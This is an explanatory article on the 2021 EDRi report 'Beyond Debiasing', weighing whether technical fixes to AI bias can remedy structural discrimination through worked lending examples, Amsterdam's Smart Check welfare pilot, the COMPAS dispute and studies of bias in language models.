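# "Beyond Debiasing": the argument that technical bias fixes cannot remedy AI's structural harms

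## The 2021 report and what debiasing means

Debiasing is the practice of changing an artificial intelligence (AI) system's training data, training procedure or outputs so that it scores better on a chosen measure of fairness. Researchers developed it mostly for systems that help someone make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. By 2020 European policymakers had taken it up too, hoping that better data would do much to prevent AI from discriminating.

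*Beyond Debiasing: Regulating AI and its Inequalities* criticises that hope at length. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, commissioned it from Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. It runs to 155 pages and came out on 21 September 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *AI cannot be regulated by technical measures alone*. Balayn and Gürses argue that debiasing cannot end discrimination whose causes lie outside the model. They also make the stronger claim that laws which rely on debiasing do harm, because they leave technology companies to decide what counts as discrimination.

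EDRi reviewed the report, but according to EDRi's announcement, *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, the text is not an official position of the network and individual members may disagree with it. The foreword is likewise best read separately from the report itself. In it, Sarah Chander, a senior policy adviser at EDRi, writes that most of AI's harms to marginalised groups come from the way systems operate within wider structural discrimination, and only some from flawed data or design. That may well be right, but Chander gives no figure for it.

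Balayn and Gürses ask where debiasing falls short, and what damage it can do, when policymakers use it against structural inequalities that technology perpetuates. They also ask whether it can still be a helpful policy response, and they would keep it for the narrow applications that suit it. Finally, they ask what other ways of framing the problem might work better.

### The policy documents

"Beyond Debiasing" starts from a sample of six documents by European institutions on AI and discrimination. The oldest is a 2019 paper on data quality by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Four date from 2020: the European Commission's White Paper on AI, the Commission's Anti-Racism Action Plan, conclusions by the Presidency of the Council of the EU on fundamental rights and AI, and a text on preventing discrimination caused by AI. The newest is the Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act.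 Balayn and Gürses wrongly introduce all six as publications of EU institutions. The text on preventing discrimination comes from the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with many members outside the EU, but their bibliography credits it to the Council of the EU.

*Beyond Debiasing* found that these documents trace discrimination mainly to flawed data. In the White Paper, for instance, the Commission worried that a system trained mostly on data from men would work less well for women. The Anti-Racism Action Plan likewise attributes discrimination to data that fail to reflect the diversity of EU society, and proposes quality requirements for training datasets.

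The evidence for this finding is stronger for some documents than for others, and it supports little more than "mainly". Balayn and Gürses's table of causes omits one of the six documents, the Council Presidency's conclusions. For the Council of Europe text, the table also lists both a lack of diversity in companies and the use of algorithms optimised for efficiency or profit without regard to equality, so its drafters considered causes well beyond the dataset. Balayn and Gürses also write that all the documents stress the need for less biased datasets, yet their table of remedies records no explicit mention of debiasing data in the Presidency's conclusions.

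The report's criticism that the documents are vague is easier to accept. They use "discrimination", "equal access" and "structural inequalities" more or less interchangeably, often without defining them. They give developers little guidance on what makes a dataset good enough, and none on what to do when the people affected by a system want different things from it. A regulator would struggle to check compliance with such requirements.

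### The vocabulary

The policy documents discuss AI in general, but research on debiasing concerns machine learning, and Balayn and Gürses discuss only that. In machine learning, developers start from a dataset of past cases. Each case has features (such as an applicant's income or credit history) and a label (loan granted or refused). An algorithm searches the cases for patterns that connect features to labels. The result is a model, in effect a set of equations, that assigns a label to each new case.

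"Bias" in this literature usually means a disparity in a model's outputs. A lending model is biased in one sense if, among applicants who would have repaid, it turns down younger people more often than older people. It is biased in another sense if it treats two applicants who differ only in age differently. Computer scientists use "unfairness" for much the same thing, and "Beyond Debiasing" does too. Statisticians also use "bias" in older, technical senses that have nothing to do with social groups.

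A fairness metric is a number that expresses such a disparity. Calculating one usually requires a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race, gender or age, that someone has chosen for checking the model. Parity means that groups score equally on the chosen metric. Debiasing tries to achieve parity, whereas a bias audit only measures whether it exists. Balayn and Gürses find both terms a little misleading, since a system can achieve statistical parity even if no one has asked what discrimination means in the setting where the system is used.

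Much of the argument in "Beyond Debiasing" depends on the difference between an output and an outcome. The output is what the model returns, such as a score of 0.7. The outcome is what happens to people because of it, such as a loan, a refusal, or a debt that someone can or cannot repay. Fairness metrics measure outputs. "Beyond Debiasing" argues that outcomes matter more for discrimination, though it does not always distinguish the two terms.

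"Beyond Debiasing" uses "structural discrimination" to mean the social conditions that generate individual instances of discrimination. The definition is adapted from the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice's definition of structural racism, and it includes historical injustice, laws, institutions, policies and economic disparities working together. Most discrimination law, by contrast, focuses on whether someone treated a particular person worse because of a protected characteristic.

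The 2021 report deliberately avoids the phrase "unbiased data", arguing that a dataset is always biased from some point of view or under some definition of bias. Its discussion of lending shows why. Suppose that young and old borrowers repay at different rates, and that the data record this accurately. Someone who thinks the data should describe the world as it is will find nothing to correct, while someone who thinks the difference in repayment results from an unfair world will call the same data distorted. Inspecting the dataset can't settle which of them is right, but a developer who tries to debias it has to side with one of them.

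### Choosing a metric

Debiasing has two steps, and the first is to pick the metric. The simplest metrics compare how often each group gets the favourable result. Suppose 200 men and 170 women apply for loans, and a model approves 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The approval rates are 50% and about 41%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives the disparate impact ratio, here 0.82, where 1 would mean equal rates. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of 0.09, where 0 would mean equal rates. (A reader who checks the report's verbal formula for the approval rate will find "false negatives" in it. It should be false positives, because an applicant whom the model wrongly approves still gets the loan.)

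Other group metrics compare mistakes. One might ask what share of the creditworthy applicants in each group the model rejects:

false negative rate = creditworthy applicants rejected ÷ all creditworthy applicants

This seems closer to what most people mean by unfair treatment, but it relies more on the data because the analyst has to assume that the labels are correct. A bank, for example, rarely finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

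Group metrics can also hide unequal treatment. A bank could approve equal percentages of men and women while picking the men at random and the women by their ability to repay. Researchers therefore devised individual metrics, which check whether similar people receive similar results. The strictest version requires that two people who are identical except for the protected attribute get the same label. Looser versions let the auditor define "similar".

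Causal metrics also take into account why a disparity arises. Balayn and Gürses use the example of university admissions. Women may have a lower admission rate because the university treats them worse, or because more of them apply to departments that reject most applicants. In the second case, the unequal rates might be fair if women choose those departments freely, but Balayn and Gürses would count the disparity as unfair if stereotypes or peer pressure steer women there. They judged such metrics nearly impossible to use in practice because whoever applies them must already know the causal relations.

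### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

The second step is to change something until the metric improves. Developers can intervene at three points, and their choice depends partly on what they can access.

Developers can change the training data. In the report's example, 1,500 women and 3,000 men applied for loans, and the lender approved 300 of the women and 900 of the men. The approval rates are 20% and 30%, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.67. A developer can give more weight to the successful female applicants by entering 100 of their records twice, or can delete the records of some successful male applicants.

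| Change to the training data | Women approved | Men approved | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 of 1,500 (20%) | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 0.67 |
| Repeat 100 approved women | 400 of 1,600 (25%) | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 0.83 |
| Remove 200 approved men | 300 of 1,500 (20%) | 700 of 2,800 (25%) | 0.80 |

Full parity by the first method would take about 214 repeated records. The developer could also switch labels, marking some refused women as approved (150 would be enough) or some approved men as refused. None of these changes gives anyone a loan, and the 100 extra women are only copied records. The developer hopes that a model trained on the adjusted records will approve new applicants at more equal rates. Balayn and Gürses claim only that the closer the ratio in the data is to 1, the more likely the model's ratio is to be close to 1 as well.

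With images and text, the equivalent is usually to gather more examples of the groups on which the model does badly. Several companies did this after public audits exposed race and gender disparities in their facial analysis systems. Filters for abusive language tend to flag harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", so developers have added more harmless sentences containing identity terms to the training data. However, someone has to think of each term, and the list of possible terms has no end.

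Developers can instead change the training procedure. Training normally adjusts a model's parameters so as to make its prediction errors as small as possible. A developer can add the fairness metric to that target, so that the procedure minimises a sum:

prediction error + λ × disparity between groups

The weight λ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller disparity. The developer can instead set a limit on the disparity and allow only models within that limit.

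Lastly, developers can leave the model alone and change its outputs. For example, a model might give each loan applicant a score between 0 and 1 and approve those above 0.5. Suppose it approves 150 of 300 women and 300 of 500 men, so that the ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.83. The model is least certain about applicants with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. If the developer refuses 50 randomly chosen men from those approved in this band, the men's approval rate falls to 50% and the ratio rises to 1, a perfect result on this metric. However, no additional woman has gained a loan, and 50 men have lost one.

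IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and the University of Chicago's Aequitas offer ready-made code for fairness metrics and debiasing methods, which makes both fairly easy to use. The toolkits vary in how much advice they include on which metric to choose.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

The simpler fix of removing race or gender from the dataset often fails, because other features carry the same information. Balayn and Gürses borrow their main example from the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. Where housing is segregated, an applicant's neighbourhood is a good stand-in, or proxy, for race, so a lender can exclude people by neighbourhood without referring to race. Other proxies are harder to spot, because some combination of musical tastes, Facebook "likes" and friends may predict membership of a group quite reliably even if no single item does.

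A developer could also try to delete the proxies, but would first have to find them, and many are useful for the prediction. Without a record of who is a woman, nobody can calculate the women's approval rate or the disparate impact ratio. Anyone who wants to measure or correct a disparity therefore needs the sensitive data that privacy law is meant to protect.

### Earlier criticism

Others had raised similar objections before Balayn and Gürses. The two cite *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) as the work of Julia Powles, who wrote it with Helen Nissenbaum. Powles and Nissenbaum argued that treating bias as a computational problem hides its social causes, and that even apparent success can have perverse consequences. Gangadharan and Niklas (2019), in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, drew on interviews with European civil society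 groups, many of which saw technology as one part of a larger system of oppression. Seeta Peña Gangadharan later helped to edit *Beyond Debiasing*. Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, criticised fairness research for setting aside any source of discrimination that it cannot trace to "discrete bad mechanisms". Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, quotes that passage in a similar argument from sociology, that reducing bias is not the same as reducing oppression. Andrew Selbst and colleagues, in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), warned that narrowly technical work misses the context in which people use a system, so a model can pass its fairness test and still do damage when an organisation uses it.

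## Why equal results across groups can leave discrimination in place

Balayn and Gürses never set out their first main argument formally, but it comes to this:

1. Debiasing acts only on measurable disparities in a model's outputs.
2. Much discrimination does not consist in such disparities.
3. So debiasing cannot be a sufficient remedy for discrimination.

The conclusion would follow even if debiasing missed only some of the harm, rather than much of it. But the amount matters for policy, because if debiasing missed only a little, it might still deserve most of a regulator's attention.

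The argument also leaves out the later effects that changing a model's outputs can have. If a university admits more women to engineering, for example, the stereotypes that kept women away may weaken. Balayn and Gürses reply that reallocating places often leaves the causes of inequality alone and can reinforce them. A debiased admissions model might reach equal overall rates by admitting more women to the subfields that women already favour, and few to the others. A developer could prevent this by requiring parity within each subfield.

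The claim that debiasing acts only on outputs was broadly right in 2021 but is less so now. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), describes a model that favours a group because of one feature and penalises it because of another. If the two effects cancel out, approval rates are equal and the usual metrics don't detect either effect. Ferrara's test first calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision. A second model then predicts people's group from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently.

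Researchers can now examine how a model reaches its results as well as the results themselves, but they are still examining the model, not what a bank or a police force does with it. The argument is just as strong if its first premise is only that debiasing changes models.

### Parity that helps nobody

In the earlier example of changing a lending model's outputs, the developer reached parity by refusing 50 more men, but could instead have approved 30 of the women the model narrowly refused.

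| | Women approved | Men approved | Disparate impact ratio | Total loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 150 of 300 (50%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.83 | 450 |
| Refuse 50 more men | 150 of 300 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 1 | 400 |
| Approve 30 more women | 180 of 300 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 1 | 480 |

The ratio is 1 in both cases, so the developer has no reason based on the ratio to prefer the change that helps someone. A bank that refused all 800 applicants would also have no gap between men and women.

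Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods reach parity by "levelling down", which means making every group worse off or lowering the better-off groups to the level of the worst-off. In their view, researchers don't measure or report enough to justify this. They propose minimum rates instead. For instance, a lender might have to approve at least a set percentage of the creditworthy applicants in every group, which would push it to improve its treatment of the worst-served group.

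A minimum rate is itself a technical constraint on a model, so the levelling-down critique is a strong objection to parity as a target but a weaker one to debiasing in general. The critique is also weaker when the number of places is fixed. If a university rejects a man, a woman may get the place, but nothing in the loan example suggests that the bank lends the money to anyone else.

### Equal outputs and unequal outcomes

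Approving 30 more women looks like the better route to parity, but whether it is better for the women depends on whether they can repay. Balayn and Gürses cite Liu, Dean, Rolf and colleagues (2018), who studied this problem in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They modelled a round of lending in which repayment raises a borrower's credit score and default lowers it. In an illustration based on US credit data, they assumed a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default. If p is the chance that a borrower repays, a loan improves that borrower's score on average only when

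75 × p > 150 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above two thirds. A cautious bank would normally refuse people near that line. If it has to approve both groups at equal rates, it may go below the line for the group with lower scores, and that group's average score then falls. Suppose the 30 additional women each had an even chance of repaying. Their scores would drop by 37.5 points on average, and the disparate impact ratio would still be 1.

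Liu and colleagues calculated these effects with a model and did not follow real borrowers. In other cases in the model, equal approval rates raise the disadvantaged group's scores. Their work therefore supports the claim that parity can do harm, but does not show how often it does.

Balayn and Gürses next describe a recruitment platform that invites equal percentages of people with and without disabilities to take an online test. If blind applicants cannot fill in the test, the invitation is useless to them. An auditor would find this disparity quickly by checking which applicants completed the test. The remedy is to make the test accessible, which cannot be done by adjusting the model that sends the invitations.

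Face recognition is a harder case for defenders of debiasing because fixing the bias can add to the harm. If a developer improves a system until it is equally accurate for every ethnic group, police who use it to target a minority can do so more efficiently. The discrimination lies in whom the police choose to look for, and changing the system's error rates would not affect that choice.

Someone usually has to act on a model's output. Not all judges follow a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and not all doctors accept a model's reading of an X-ray. A judge could make biased decisions with unbiased predictions, or correct for biased ones. Balayn and Gürses mention that an organisation might continuously monitor its staff's decisions, but they worry about the surveillance this would involve.

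"Beyond Debiasing" is less persuasive when it objects that a system can count as "unbiased" if it spreads bad outcomes evenly, such as poor working conditions for job seekers of every group. This is a good reason not to equate "unbiased" with "acceptable". But treating everyone equally badly is not obviously discrimination, so the example does little to support an argument about discrimination.

### What comparisons between subgroups miss

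Group metrics usually compare people by one attribute at a time, such as sex or race. For example, a model might screen four equally large groups of job applicants and select 60% of the white women and the Black men, but 40% of the white men and the Black women. Women and men would both have a selection rate of 50%, and so would Black and white applicants. The difference in selection rates appears only when applicants are compared by sex and race together.

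Checking every combination of protected attributes is difficult because the number of groups grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and many of those groups will contain very few people. Ferrara warns that measurements for such small groups vary so much by chance that auditors raise false alarms, while a fixed threshold can miss real disparities in larger groups. The thesis proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and identify when there are too few data to judge.

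Balayn and Gürses also raise an objection that better statistics would not answer. Scholars and activists developed the idea of intersectionality to expose forms of discrimination against Black women that institutions failed to recognise, because people tended to picture racism through the experience of Black men and sexism through that of white women. On this view, a lesbian with a Maghrebi background may be treated differently in kind from other women or other people of Maghrebi origin. A table of selection rates can show that she does worse, but not what people did to her or why. Anyone who relies on such a table also assumes that discrimination differs between people only in amount.

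That seems right, but Balayn and Gürses also claim that comparing subgroups eliminates the possibility of contesting intersectional discrimination, which is too strong. A Black woman who can point to the 40% in the example above has better grounds for a complaint than one who can't.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran an unusually well-documented test of debiasing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, so a wrongful investigation is a real burden. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, choose them more accurately, and avoid bias.

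Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model. They published a narrative account, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), and a technical one, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports).

The model used 15 features, which did not include sex, nationality or age, and the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. As its fairness metric the city chose the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged:

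people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group

The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants, a relative difference of about 30%. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among those who had not merited investigation. In tests, this removed most of the disparity by nationality. The city did not try to correct other disparities, and it had not checked for any by parenthood. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that this gap was wider after the reweighting.

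From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The disparities came back in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
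| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model probably flagged too many people because the city set the threshold too low. More than half of the cases in the training data merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

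Balayn and Gürses had warned of something like this. A system can look unbiased in development and turn out biased on new data because different people apply, the organisation collects data differently, or what the system is meant to predict has changed. They wrote in 2021 that no principled method existed for dealing with such biases. Nobody has established which of these changes, if any, was responsible in Amsterdam. Chance may also have played a part, since 1,600 applications produce fairly few wrongful flags to compare between groups, and Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22%. The city ran the tests itself because data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records. It could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

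In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model.

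As De Koning's wish suggests, the Amsterdam case is limited as evidence that debiasing is insufficient. Parity did not last there, but that was a practical failure that better methods might have prevented. The argument against relying on debiasing concerns what remains wrong even when parity lasts.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates, raised this kind of objection. The city dropped age and other variables from the model in response to the council's feedback. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because, according to its letter, only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection would still apply to a model that wrongly flagged every group at the same rate.

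Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, similarly argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing discrimination requires addressing its underlying causes, and that adding some optimisation afterwards is not enough. Weerts still finds it difficult to say whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect fraud.

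### Language models

Smart Check was a small model with 15 inputs. Employers now also use large language models, which generate text and can assess CVs. Developers train these models to avoid prejudiced answers. Two studies from 2025 give quite different impressions of how well debiasing works on them.

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2025) examined eight models that did well on standard bias tests. They adapted a method from psychology that uses people's word associations to reveal stereotypes they would not endorse. They also asked the models to choose between people, such as which of two candidates should get which job. Stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health appeared throughout. GPT-4, for example, tended to recommend candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work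 and candidates with white-sounding names for supervisory posts.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success in reducing disparities between groups. Telling a model to avoid discrimination had worked in simple tests, but it stopped working once they added realistic details such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. They next located the patterns in a model's internal calculations that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the model was running. This usually reduced the disparities to below 1%, and always to 2.5% or less, with little loss of performance.

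This is good evidence that debiasing can work, at least for models whose internal calculations the developer can reach, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole approach because of Amsterdam. However, Karvonen and Marks measured which candidates a model would invite to an interview, and their method can't affect what happens at the interview. Bai and colleagues found discrimination by measuring outputs in a better way, so their study doesn't show that discrimination can escape measurement altogether. It does show that a good score on one test may guarantee little. Both teams studied models that developers have since replaced, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

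### The comparison with human decisions

Balayn and Gürses raise the objection that people discriminate too, so it may be unfair to demand more of a model than of a caseworker. They promise to address this comparison in the next part of their report but never quite do. They mention that a human lender could offer a different interest rate where a model can only accept or refuse. They also argue that companies that replace call-centre staff with chatbots shift burdens onto customers, especially people with disabilities, and that automated health care could make human attention a luxury. These are sensible reasons to ask what else automation changes, but they are not evidence that people discriminate less than models do.

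The argument that debiasing is insufficient does not depend on showing that human alternatives are better, since debiasing could fail to remedy discrimination even if they were all worse. The comparison matters more when an organisation is deciding whether to use a model at all, because an imperfect model might still improve on what it replaces.

Amsterdam had to make that decision, and it had unusually good information because it had also tested its caseworkers for bias. They wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to relying on these caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.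 The city promised a report on that bias, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

It is hard to say whether the model or the caseworkers screened applications more fairly, because accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two, while Pulitzer Center's article says a human reviewed the same applications. Although the model was trained on past investigations, its first version erred against men and non-Dutch applicants, the opposite of the caseworkers' pattern, so the caseworkers' bias does not simply explain the model's.

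Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the council had always thought so. But she and other advocates thought other problems were more important than the choice between caseworkers and a model. They wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in a recipient's circumstances, and officials' distrust of recipients.

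## Who chooses the measure of fairness, and which harms lie outside the model

The second main argument in *Beyond Debiasing* is about power:

1. Fairness metrics conflict, so someone has to choose between them.
2. The choice is political, because each metric serves some people better than others.
3. Laws that require debiasing leave the choice to providers.
4. So a government that relies on such laws lets providers decide what counts as discrimination.

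This argument does not depend on debiasing working badly, because even if every method worked perfectly, the provider would still have chosen which kind of fairness people got.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between metrics concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over two years. An early version of Chouldechova's paper on the dispute (2016) gives the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

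Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant much the same for both groups, which was also true. The error rates imply that about 62% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk went on to reoffend.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both sides could be right. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 500 in group A and 300 in group B reoffend. In both groups the tool flags 70% of the reoffenders, and 70% of the people it flags reoffend.

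| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (12.9%) |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as such a person in group B. The general relation is

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − false negative rate)

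Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it misses.

The formula follows from counting people. If a share p of a group reoffends, the tool correctly flags p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − precision) ÷ precision people wrongly. The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of non-reoffenders, who make up 1 − p of the group. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

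A developer could instead equalise the error rates by letting the tool flag 30% of the non-reoffenders in group B (210 people) as well. Only half of the flagged people in group B would then reoffend, compared with 70% in group A, so a judge would have reason to take a flag less seriously in group B.

People will disagree about which disparity is worse. A high false positive rate is the greatest concern for a defendant who is not going to reoffend, while a judge may care more that a flag indicates the same risk for everyone. Chouldechova shows that if flagged defendants receive a longer sentence, the gap between the groups' average sentences among people who do not reoffend is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added a year, the Broward County rates would give Black non-reoffenders an average of 2.6 months more than white ones. But some courts use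 risk scores to decide who gets support, and a wrong flag may then benefit the defendant, so choosing the right metric requires knowing what the score is for.

The base rates are open to dispute too. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, they will record more reoffending there. Balayn and Gürses cite the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who traces the conflict between metrics to different beliefs about why groups differ. Someone who blames unfair inequalities has reason to want equal outputs, and someone who credits individual choices has reason to accept the records and compare error rates. (Their summary pairs these beliefs and metrics the wrong way round.)

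### How far the conflict goes

Balayn and Gürses overstate the result when they write that only one of the parity metrics can hold and that the others "statistically cannot". In the table above, precision and the false negative rate are both equal, so two metrics hold at once. A developer could also equalise both error rates and give up equal precision. Chouldechova ruled out only the combination of all three.

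Even that combination is possible if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly, but neither condition is likely to hold for a tool that predicts crime. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result about risk scores around the same time, and it also concerns a particular set of metrics.

The formula also does not fix the size of the imbalance. With the base rates in Broward County, a tool with equal precision and equal false negative rates would have wrongly flagged Black defendants at about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS did so at nearly twice the rate, partly because it missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Unequal base rates therefore explain why there was a gap, but Northpointe did not have to accept one of that size.

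In practice, conflicts between fairness metrics can be mild. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Andrew Bell and colleagues allowed small differences between groups and found many models that nearly satisfied supposedly incompatible metrics, including on five real datasets. In 2021, Kit Rodolfa and colleagues studied the related trade-off between fairness and accuracy in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, and found they could reduce disparities with a negligible loss of accuracy. Their cases mostly involved giving scarce help to people who needed it, so the finding may not apply to sentencing.

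These results weaken the first premise of the power argument but leave its conclusion mostly intact. Even if metrics never conflicted, a provider would have plenty of discretion, because someone still has to decide how small a difference is small enough, which groups to compare, and which mistakes matter.

### How a provider can shape an audit

A provider may be able to pass a bias audit through its choice of test data, without falsifying anything. Balayn and Gürses imagine auditing a tool like COMPAS on a dataset that contains only a few Black defendants, all with low-risk profiles. The tool would appear to give Black and white defendants favourable results at similar rates, however it treated other Black defendants.

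An audit cannot find a disparity in a category that it leaves out. Javier Sánchez-Monedero, Lina Dencik and Lilian Edwards studied companies that sell software for screening job applicants and claim that it is unbiased. According to Balayn and Gürses, the study found that some of these companies treated gender as binary and did not check for discrimination by social class or disability. Comparing people by only one attribute at a time can also hide disparities between subgroups.

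Someone then has to decide how much disparity is acceptable. Ferrara notes that practitioners often compare a score with a fixed threshold such as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a disparate impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. A system with a ratio of 0.82 passes that test but would fail if the threshold were 0.9. The result also depends on whether disparity is measured as a difference or a ratio. If a model selects 1% of women and 2% of men, the difference is one percentage point, which seems harmless, but the ratio is 0.5. A provider that experiments before choosing a metric and a threshold can pick the pair that makes its system look best.

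Providers have reasons to take advantage of this. Debiasing can cost money, delay a launch and lower accuracy. When several companies contribute to one system, each can leave the job to the others. Outsiders may struggle to check the results. In 2021, Facebook cut off researchers who were collecting data about its advertising system.

It is less clear how often providers manipulate bias audits. The hiring study shows that companies tested for few kinds of discrimination, but not that they meant to mislead anyone, and employers may have no data on applicants' social class. The doubtful audits that Balayn and Gürses cite, at Google and Amazon, were about privacy.

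The third premise, that debiasing laws leave the choice to providers, is true of only some laws. A legislature or regulator could set the metric, the groups and the threshold itself. Balayn and Gürses mention that a public authority could choose, but they doubt that people would agree on the choice, because several studies have found that people from different backgrounds favour different metrics. They add that structural inequalities are "not solvable from a centralised vantage point". That seems too strong, because parliaments make discrimination law centrally, often without consensus, and few people see that as a reason not to make it.

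Without a debiasing law, the provider already decides how its model treats people and may not have to explain the decision to anyone. A duty to debias could at least force it to write its choice down. The duty would increase the provider's power mainly if it displaced a stronger protection, for example if a court treated a good fairness score as an answer to a complaint, or if legislators dropped a proposed ban because companies had promised to debias.

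### Four other ways to look at AI

A government could take the choice of fairness metric away from providers and still miss many harms. Balayn and Gürses devote about 30 pages to harms that no fairness metric would measure, which they group into four "views" of AI.

The machine learning view covers whether a task makes sense at all, and whether anyone should want a machine to do it. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to train image classifiers, included the label "orphan", but a photograph does not show whether someone's parents are alive. A model that applied the label with equal error rates across ethnic groups would satisfy a fairness metric even though the label would still be meaningless. Balayn and Gürses add that scientific approval is not enough to justify a task, since eugenics and phrenology once had it.

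The production view covers the work, data, energy and materials that go into an AI system. In 2019, a Google contractor reportedly sought out homeless people to collect face scans for the Pixel 4 phone. Google wanted diverse faces so that the phone would recognise everyone equally well, so in this case the harm came from an attempt to avoid bias. The production view also includes the low-paid workers who label training data, often at home on their own computers, and the mining and electricity behind the hardware. Supply chains raise a further problem, because a company may buy a model that its provider has debiased for a generic population and use it on people for whom nobody has tested it.

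The infrastructural view is about who owns the clouds, phones and sensor networks on which AI services run. When thousands of organisations rely on one company's model, that company's decisions affect them all. Google's image recognition service was more likely to mistake a thermometer for a gun when the hand holding it had darker skin. Balayn and Gürses report that Google could only make the service apply the label "gun" less readily. They use this case to show the limits of debiasing, but it also shows how one company's workaround reaches every customer at once. The scholars they cite disagree on whether computational infrastructure keeps competitors out. Some say that few organisations can afford the necessary resources, but according to a more recent article, renting computing power has made it cheaper to enter the market.

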